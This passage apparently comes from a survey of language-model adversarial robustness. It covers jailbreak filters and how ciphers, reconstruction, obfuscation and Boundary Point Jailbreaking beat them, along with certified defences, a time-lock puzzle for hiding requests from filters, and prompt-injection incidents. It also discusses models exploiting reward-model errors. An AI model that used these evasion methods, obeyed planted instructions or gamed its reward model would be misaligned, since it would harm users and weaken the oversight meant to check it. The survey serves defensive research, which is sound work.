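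The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if they keep increasing both model size and adversarial training. They extrapolate this from results on classifiers and with GCG, which takes a lot of compute to generate training attacks. Embedding attacks would reduce the compute defenders need, but an unfamiliar attack shifted the balance toward the attacker in the study's tests.

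Later training can also reduce any advantage. *Risk Under Pressure* found that safety declined after two common later stages: training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. It attributes the decline to preference data that contained few attacks and to a simple right-or-wrong reward that does little to preserve appropriate refusals.

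## Filters, randomisation, longer reasoning and formal guarantees

Developers can also defend a model while it is in use. They can screen prompts and answers with a second model, run the model on several altered copies of a prompt, or give it more time to reason. Most of these defences don't change the model's weights, so a company can update the defences quickly, and some come with mathematical guarantees.

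### Screening prompts and answers

An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the model's answer. Each estimates how likely the text is to be harmful, and the software blocks the text if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This reduces the open-ended problem to a choice between two labels, but leaves the filter vulnerable to adversarial examples, as ordinary classifiers are. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, trained a small classifier that detected all 120 harmful prompts in its test set. They then adapted GCG to attack it, and 12 added tokens were enough to cut its detection rate to zero.

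An attacker who wants harmful information has to do more than fool one classifier. Let F(x′) be 1 if the input classifier blocks the prompt x′, and G(y) be 1 if the output classifier blocks the model's answer y. The attack succeeds only if

F(x′) = 0, G(y) = 0 and y ∈ U,

where U is again the set of forbidden outputs. The attacker does not write y, so they need a prompt that makes the model disguise its own answer in a way they can still read. Heavier disguises are harder for the classifiers to recognise, but also harder for the model to handle. Even so, adaptive attacks broke all four of the prompt-injection filters tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

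### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input classifier and an output classifier on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution. The rules list permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests on each topic, with harmful and harmless answers. Other steps translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

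The output classifier can stop an answer partway through. After each token t, it estimates the probability pₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. With y = 1 for a harmful answer and y = 0 for a harmless one, training minimises

−Σ [ y · log pₜ + (1 − y) · log(1 − pₜ) ]

together with an ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Sharma and colleagues got better results when they replaced pₜ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the software works, since it stops at the first estimate above the threshold and cannot take the decision back.

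They first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could win up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, here meaning one strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered.

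The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page accompanying the paper, reports on an improved version that cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The improved version used 23.7% more compute than the model without classifiers.

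Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. The system held for five days, but by the end four participants had answers to all eight questions, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for chemical names. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but a company under real attack could update them.

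### Reading the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploit filters that check prompts and answers separately. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a request through a harmless-looking document, such as a computer program, and tells the model to assemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in a code that the prompt defines, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". An output classifier that never reads the prompt lacks the definitions needed to decode the answer. Glukhov and colleagues had already identified this weakness in theory.

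Such disguises also make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, along with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the guarded model has already computed:

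pₜ = sigmoid( W · hₜ + b )

Here hₜ contains the activations from every layer at token t, and W and b are learned. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token does not stop an answer. It also gives most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe does not have to label the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmful. In use, about 5.5% of traffic goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

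The table compares the four designs. A serious breach is a strategy that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative compute cost | Serious breaches found | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
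| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost has clearly fallen. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but this is relative to the original system's refusal rate of 0.38%, and the separate classifiers in the table already refused far less often than that.

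The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last designs had the same underlying rate of breaches, and breaches were independent, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 breaches would occur in the last design. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but experts working outside the reward programme found some for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

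The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on such filters that relies only on whether each input was blocked. According to the institute, it was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers and against an input classifier from OpenAI. Hiding a classifier's scores is therefore not enough to stop an automated search, but a company can still watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

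A company can also add a filter without retraining the model. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users until the controls ended on June 30. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the solution for Fable 5, a single filter against one technique for finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a filter may do nothing against other techniques, and it protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors.

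### Randomised smoothing

A certificate, unlike a test, rules out every attack within a stated set, including attacks that nobody has invented. For large networks, researchers often use randomised smoothing, which *PDA* (2026) describes as a majority vote under random noise. Instead of classifying an image x once, the smoothed classifier g adds noise many times and returns the most common label:

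g(x) = the label c with the highest P[ f(x + noise) = c ]

A small change to the image barely alters the set of noisy copies, so it can change only a few votes. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. The label then cannot change unless the attacker moves the image by more than

s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.58. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a move of 1.74, so this certificate would not cover the full budget of the standard test.

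Text needs a different kind of noise. The method in *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words, replaces them with similar ones and takes the majority vote over the resulting labels. Ten good summaries of an email, however, will probably all be different, so none can win a majority. Researchers therefore have to reduce each answer to a label such as "harmful" or "harmless" before they can smooth a language model.

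Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied this idea to jailbreaks after noticing that GCG suffixes usually stop working when a few characters change. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Generate an answer to every copy.
3. Use a judge to label each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. Return one of the answers that has the majority label.

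Without the defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character swaps, both rates could fall below 1%. PAIR writes readable prompts that survive character changes better, and its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 fell by only half. The defence also damages ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

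Robey and colleagues give a guarantee for attacks that are k-unstable, meaning that they fail whenever at least k characters of the suffix change. If α is the probability that a random copy defeats the attack, the defence works with probability

Σ over t ≥ N/2 of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For α = 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4%. The calculation is sound, but it assumes something about the attack, and an attacker is free to look for a suffix that survives small changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that k-instability rarely holds in practice, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It therefore allows an attack to survive with a small probability ε. Its bounds use data from GCG and PAIR, so a new kind of attack could still fall outside them.

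### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues give a guarantee that holds however the attacker found the added text. Their procedure, erase-and-check, deletes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time. It runs a safety filter on the original prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose the filter flags "how to build a bomb", but an attacker appends two tokens, A and B, that make the filter miss it. If each word is one token and d = 3, the procedure works as follows.

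| Tokens erased | Text that the filter reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | how to build a bomb A B | Harmless |
| 1 | how to build a bomb A | Harmless |
| 2 | how to build a bomb | Harmful, so the prompt is blocked |
| 3 | how to build a | No longer needed |

Erasing two tokens restores the original prompt, so it makes no difference what A and B are. For a prompt P that the filter flags, the certificate is

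erase-and-check(P + α) = harmful, for every added text α of at most d tokens.

The guarantee does not hold if the attacker adds four tokens, because the procedure then never recovers P, or if the filter misses P in the first place. A user who puts the request into a story has written a new prompt, which the filter has to recognise separately. The certificate covers only the filter's classification of the prompt, not the meaning of any answer, since the procedure never runs the model it protects.

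Kumar and colleagues could calculate the certified detection rate without running any attacks, because it is at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. That accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with the small trained classifier. With up to 20 tokens erased, the two versions correctly passed about 97% and 98% of harmless prompts.

Some false alarms are hard to avoid. "How to build a bomb shelter" is a harmless request, but erasing the last word leaves a harmful one, "How to build a bomb". Kumar and colleagues trained the small classifier to accept fragments of harmless prompts, but if it accepts this fragment, it will also accept the same words sent as a complete prompt.

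The procedure needs many more checks if the attacker can add tokens anywhere, not just at the end. For a prompt of 30 tokens, it takes 21 checks to cover a suffix of up to 20 tokens, 411 to cover one block of up to 20 tokens at any position, and 768,212 to cover up to six scattered tokens. With the small classifier, protection against six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions was much faster and detected over 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes, but it gives no certificate, and those suffixes were built to fool only the filter, not the whole procedure.

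### Newer certificates

More recent certificates cover more kinds of change, but still for a fixed label. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the fixed structure of a prompt intact, randomly remove tokens from the rest, and train the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters.

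The guarantee limits how many tokens the attacker may change. In a simple version of the argument, each copy keeps k of n tokens at random, and the attacker has changed r of them. The probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

If each copy keeps k = 10 of the prompt's n = 50 tokens, the share of copies without a changed token is 80% when one token has changed, 50% when three have and 0.3% when 20 have. Only the other copies can vote differently. With one changed token, at most 20% of the votes can switch, so a refusal that had more than 70% of the votes keeps its majority. With 20 changed tokens, the length of a typical GCG suffix, nearly every vote could switch, so there is no guarantee. Keeping fewer tokens strengthens the guarantee but leaves the model less of the prompt to read. Erase-and-check avoids this problem because a single flagged version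 is enough to block the prompt, and Kumar and colleagues obtained much better guarantees with it than with smoothing.

Other work extends smoothing to images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies vision-language models against changes to the image, and calls the choice of suitable noise for text prompts an open problem. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) handles discrete changes, such as an added suffix, together with continuous ones. It computes a lower bound on a classifier's smoothed score that holds for any attack within set limits on both kinds of change. None of these methods certifies that a free-form answer is true or useful.

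### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

There are also proofs of what filters cannot do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The attacker multiplies two large primes p and q to get n, picks a random number r, and computes the key

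r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. Anyone who knows only n apparently has to do all t squarings, one after another. The attacker knows p and q and can take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the key is 2^4 = 16. Ten squarings give the same number, but take longer.

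The attacker uses this key to encrypt a harmful request, which makes it look like random data. A small language model normally chooses its words using random draws. The attacker replaces those draws with the encrypted data and has the small model write an innocent-looking prompt, such as a question about gardening. The target model recovers the data from the choice of words, does the t squarings, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that doesn't have time to do t squarings cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary gardening question.

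The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that there are many possible innocent prompts, and that the target model contains the decoding procedure. Ball and colleagues consider the difference in speed realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and the developer would then have to make the filter safe too. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that any current model is one of them.

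Two further theorems cover much more powerful filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another theorem covers output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model. It assumes that an answer's harm depends on a puzzle hidden in it, which neither the model nor the filter can solve. A bomb recipe is very different, because an expert can recognise its danger by reading it.

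Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived, but argue that security flaws that once looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. The reconstruction attacks on Anthropic's filters already use a similar principle without cryptography, since the model assembles a request that the input classifier missed.

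Developers have several options despite this result. A filter can still stop most real attacks, and output filters can work well where harmful answers are easy to recognise. Developers can also pay for a filter as capable as the model. The theorem applies only to filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not rule out probes that read activations, though it does not show that they would work. Systems such as CaMeL limit what an agent can do without needing to recognise a harmful prompt. Ball and colleagues conclude that a model's judgment of harm cannot be left to an external filter.

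### More time to reason

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can improve its judgment. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without any adversarial training for the tasks. In an arithmetic test, the model had to ignore a marked passage, which one attack filled with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the rate rose first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

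Longer reasoning also helped when the attacker planted instructions on a web page, reducing the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. It helped against attacks on the embeddings too, although an attacker with enough freely chosen vectors still succeeded nearly every time. In a blind test with 40 human attackers, finding a working prompt took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. The average was close to 16 at all three levels in between, so the improvement was not steady.

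More reasoning made little difference when another language model could freely rewrite harmful requests. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often removed any sign of bad intent, for instance by turning a request for help with hiding a dangerous plan into a request for a general comparison of privacy tools. The judge compared the answer with the original request and counted a success, but the model's policy may well have allowed the answer. More reasoning cannot help a model make the right decision if its policy does not specify what that decision is.

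The arithmetic test has no such ambiguity. According to the paper, to respond safely a model must separate instructions from data, and it needs clear rules that it knows and can apply to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules. An attacker may also try to shorten the reasoning. A "think less" prompt worked on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview, and a developer could detect it by watching for unusually short reasoning.

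Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that some later, smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when made to reason for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and proposes that it helps more the closer the attacked input is to the training data. This would fit the results for images, where reasoning improved an o1 model's accuracy on altered pictures made to fool an older system but gave GPT-5 almost no protection against M-Attack-V2.

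Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning made models consistently less robust when the attacker could read the reasoning steps. A longer text has more places where forbidden content can appear. A company can hide the reasoning of a model it runs on its own servers, but anyone who runs an open model can read every step.

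## What the weakness means for AI safety

Adversarial examples can lead to harm in three ways. A user can jailbreak a model to get help with something dangerous. A third party can plant text or images that make a model act against its user's interests. A model in training can learn to exploit errors in a second model that scores its answers, even though nobody intends this.

### Users who want dangerous help

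A user on the first route needs access to a capable model, a jailbreak that works on it, and the means to act on the answer. They gain only if the model provides something they could not easily get from a search engine or from an open model without safeguards.

Anthropic reported the clearest documented case in November 2025. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Kothamasu and colleagues later measured the same weakness by giving agents harmful tasks one step at a time.

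AI agents have also helped with ordinary theft. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one operator used them to automate more than 100 attacks, compromise 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 card records. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in the same month, the Spanish data protection agency reported the country's first data breach by an AI agent. Such thefts are evidence about adversarial robustness only if the criminals had to overcome a model's refusals. They may not have had to, because a criminal can remove the safety training from an open model or ask only for steps that no model would refuse.

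More capable models can do more harm when they comply with dangerous requests. A weak model may give vague or wrong instructions, whereas a strong one may give correct instructions or carry out the attack itself.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can also make a strong model perform like a weak one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses this way. To avoid having to judge harmful answers, the researchers used questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on its existing safety training, and reworded arithmetic problems to be about subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking. After jailbreaking each model, they calculated

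jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

Accuracy after the jailbreak is measured only on questions the model answered, so refusals do not increase the tax. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR imposed a tax of up to 91%, which would leave about 8% correct. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The largest tax on Haiku was 26%. The tax had no clear relation to the jailbreak's success rate, the difficulty of the questions or the size of the model.

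Souly and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with a different method. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that only two of the 38 jailbreaks they evaluated had meaningful success while keeping the model reasonably capable. One was PAIR, even though models attacked with it did very badly on school mathematics. The loss of capability therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the attack. Wrapping a request in a story may do little damage to general advice but distract a model from a calculation.

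More recent results are less reassuring. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology questions. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%.

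Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and the stronger models were better at decoding them. This may explain why Nikolić and colleagues, whose attacks included no ciphers, found no benefit from larger models.

A jailbreak that barely reduces the model's accuracy helps an attacker only if it also gets past the filters, and most of the 28 jailbreaks did not. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated attack. On 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% of the exchanges passed Anthropic's deployed classifier, depending on the model, and the attack reduced accuracy on the harmless questions by less than 5%. The attack adds a prefix that misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the prefix and answer normally. Prefixes that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not make the answers worse.

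Jailbreaks still make models less accurate, a loss called the jailbreak tax. Across all the models, they reduced accuracy by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, the average loss was 40%. A criminal who needs a long series of correct steps may therefore get less from a jailbreak than one who needs a fact. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

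### Third parties who turn a model against its user

To attack someone else's agent, a third party has to place text or an image where the agent will read it, and the agent needs access to something the attacker wants. The attacker does not need an account with the company that runs the model. All the requests come from the victim, so banning suspicious users does not help.

Most of the public evidence still comes from demonstrations. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent, within ten days in July 2026. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reports that by August, criminals were developing their own tools for planting instructions.

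Legitimate businesses have tried prompt injection too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent visiting agents prompts asking for their operating instructions and data from their users' computers. The company described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

In August 2025, someone published tampered versions of Nx, a widely used programming tool. Code in these versions started AI coding assistants installed on developers' computers and prompted them to look for files containing passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The thieves obtained credentials this way, but they could already run programs on those computers, so the assistants only made the search easier.

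The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved an AI tool. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers held a fake job interview with an engineer, who ran their malicious code on a work computer. On October 20 they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, through which they compromised two colleagues' computers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to take the money. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the same sequence.

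Nothing in this account involves an input that fooled a model, so the theft is not a documented adversarial attack on one. The attackers may have used the tool with the engineer's own access, in which case it did what an authorised user asked. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would make sense whether or not the model was fooled. Ori Segal, the head of a security company, told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the other steps did not need a model. The theft is still a reason to limit what internal AI tools can reach.

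Prompt injection becomes more dangerous as agents gain permissions and skill. People give better agents more access and supervise them less, so a hijacked agent can do more before anyone notices. Many people also use the same few models, so a planted instruction that works on one user's agent will probably work on others. Developers have reduced the chance that an injection succeeds against any one agent, but an attacker who publishes a web page may reach thousands of them.

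### Errors in the model that gives the score

The third route needs no attacker. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher at the non-profit FAR.AI, argues that most plans for making advanced AI safe rely on helper models, which train or check a main model. In ordinary training, the helper is a reward model, which scores the main model's answers. In more ambitious proposals, helpers assist people in judging work that people would find too difficult to check alone. Gleave worries that helpers, like all current models, have adversarial examples, and that a main model trained on a helper's feedback will tend to find them.

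The danger depends on whether the main model has both the incentive and the ability to exploit the helper. Gleave rates training on a reward model as high-risk, because every answer that fools the reward model earns a higher score. Training a model to copy human examples creates much less incentive. A tool that only inspects the finished model creates little, but creates some if developers keep adjusting a model that fails until it passes. Gleave worries less about outsiders fooling a main model with good aims than about errors in a helper, because those errors can affect the aims themselves.

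A developer uses a reward model because people cannot rate millions of answers. The reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, and training then adjusts the main model's weights θ to

maximise over θ: E[ R̂(x, y) ], where y is drawn from P_θ(y | x).

Here x is a request, y is the main model's answer and R̂ is the reward model's score. Let R be the answer's true quality. The reward model receives y as part of its input, so an answer with a high R̂ and a low R is an input on which it fails. Training makes such answers more likely because the reward model scores them too highly. Geisler and colleagues used nearly the same objective for jailbreaks, but they changed the prompt instead of the weights.

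Even a search without gradients can find these errors. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If a few worthless answers get the maximum score, a larger sample is more likely to include one, just as more attempts make a jailbreak more likely to succeed. With a large enough n, the developer can become almost certain to select a worthless answer.

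This is over-optimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it in an artificial setting. A "gold" reward model took the place of human raters and labelled the training data for a second reward model. The researchers then optimised answers for the second model's score and checked them with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β log d),

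where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the main model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. The constants α and β depend on such things as the reward model's size and training data. The score starts at zero, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and returns to zero when d is e times larger, or about 2.7 times. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, quality peaks at a distance of 2.7. Beyond 7.4, the answers are worse than before training began.

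### How far the comparison holds

Over-optimisation works much like an adversarial attack. In both, a search changes a network's input to raise a number, and a longer search finds more of the network's errors. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward. The penalty works somewhat like the budget ε, because it keeps answers close to ones that the reward model can judge reliably. When the search has more freedom, it can produce gibberish with a top score, as the experiments on RewardBench 2 showed.

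Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model for the main model to fool. Some training methods adjust the main model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The formula above fitted the results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer, but correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. This looks more like learning misleading patterns from limited data than like an attack on a fixed target.

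*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats over-optimisation as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it. The law also applies without neural networks, as with exam results and sales targets. A reward model can also predict human ratings perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, it will train the main model to sound confident. Making the reward model more robust would not fix this, because the weakness is in the raters' judgement.

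The developer also has control over this search that it wouldn't have over a criminal's. It can stop training near the peak, collect new human ratings for the answers that now score highest, and retrain the reward model. This works only while people can recognise bad answers. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a more capable main model might find answers that mislead both the reward model and the raters, such as a proof with a subtle gap or a program that passes its tests without doing the job.

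Gleave therefore recommends that developers plan for helper models that sometimes fail. Developers could keep some checks out of training and use several kinds of helper, so that an answer that fools one may not fool the rest. Adding more models of a similar kind would help less, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same mistakes.

### What happened with superhuman Go programs

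The problem would matter less if models became more robust as they became more capable. The board game Go is an unusually good test of whether they do, because Go programs have long been far better than any human. Robustness should also be easier in Go than in conversation, since the rules are fixed and every opponent is trying to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did not play Go well, but it won by drawing KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger KataGo failed to notice in time. Human experts learned the trick and could consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

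Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, according to Gleave. KataGo is already strongly superhuman when it searches 2,048 positions per move. Searching more positions made it harder to beat, but the adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million per move.

KataGo can be highly skilled and still have this weakness because the two show up in different positions. A program's strength reflects how it plays in positions that arise when both sides try to play well, and KataGo had learned mostly from games against itself. The adversary steered the game into positions that good players rarely reach. If such positions arise in one ordinary game in 10,000, a program that always loses from them still appears almost perfect in ordinary games, but an opponent who can bring them about will win nearly every time.

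*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three repairs: training programs on positions constructed by hand, training them repeatedly against new adversaries, and changing the design of the network. Newly trained adversaries beat all the repaired programs, including those that resisted the known attacks. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs had learned to recognise particular examples but not the general danger.

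The Go results show that superhuman average performance does not guarantee robustness, but they do not establish that every capable system must remain exploitable. A language model learns from far more varied material than games against itself, and a company can update it after an attack. The Go adversary also practised extensively against a fixed opponent. Few outside attackers get that much practice against a commercial chatbot, but a model in training gets it against its reward model.

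### Whether rising costs are enough

Someone less worried can accept all of this and point out that a jailbreak has to get past the model's training, input and output filters, and often human review. Companies can also ban accounts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and a company bans each account after ten failures, each account has about a 1% chance of success, so an attacker needs around 100 accounts on average. Newer models are also harder to attack in some respects. *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for two of them.

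These safeguards may deter most casual offenders, and the rarity of documented disasters is some evidence that they help. They are less effective against attackers with money, time or automated tools. Agents like those of Ma and colleagues do not need a universal jailbreak because they can look for a new one for each request. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the classifier and avoided the jailbreak tax, though its search triggers many blocks that a company can detect.

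The main reply is that rare failures matter more as models become more capable. Roughly,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

If better safeguards cut the chance of success from 1% to 0.1% while the harm from a success grows a hundredfold, the expected harm still rises tenfold. For most crimes, how often attackers succeed matters more than the harm from any one success, so making attacks harder is a good strategy. But even one success may be too many if it produces a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

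However, the harm from each successful attack does not have to rise as fast as a model's test scores. Someone who wants to make a weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Defenders can also use better models to find software flaws before criminals do or to detect attacks in progress. Gleave also points to cryptography, where codebreakers defeated ciphers for centuries before mathematicians designed ones that have withstood decades of attack. Robustness could follow a similar course, but researchers have not yet found a comparably durable defense for machine learning models.

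### What safety frameworks require

The large developers have published frameworks that specify the safeguards a model needs once it could help someone cause a catastrophe. Their robustness requirements mostly concern malicious users. The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 required the company to show by testing that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to extract such help consistently. Anthropic also had to combine several layers of defence, monitor use and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. The word "consistently" allows for occasional failures, which is one reason Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

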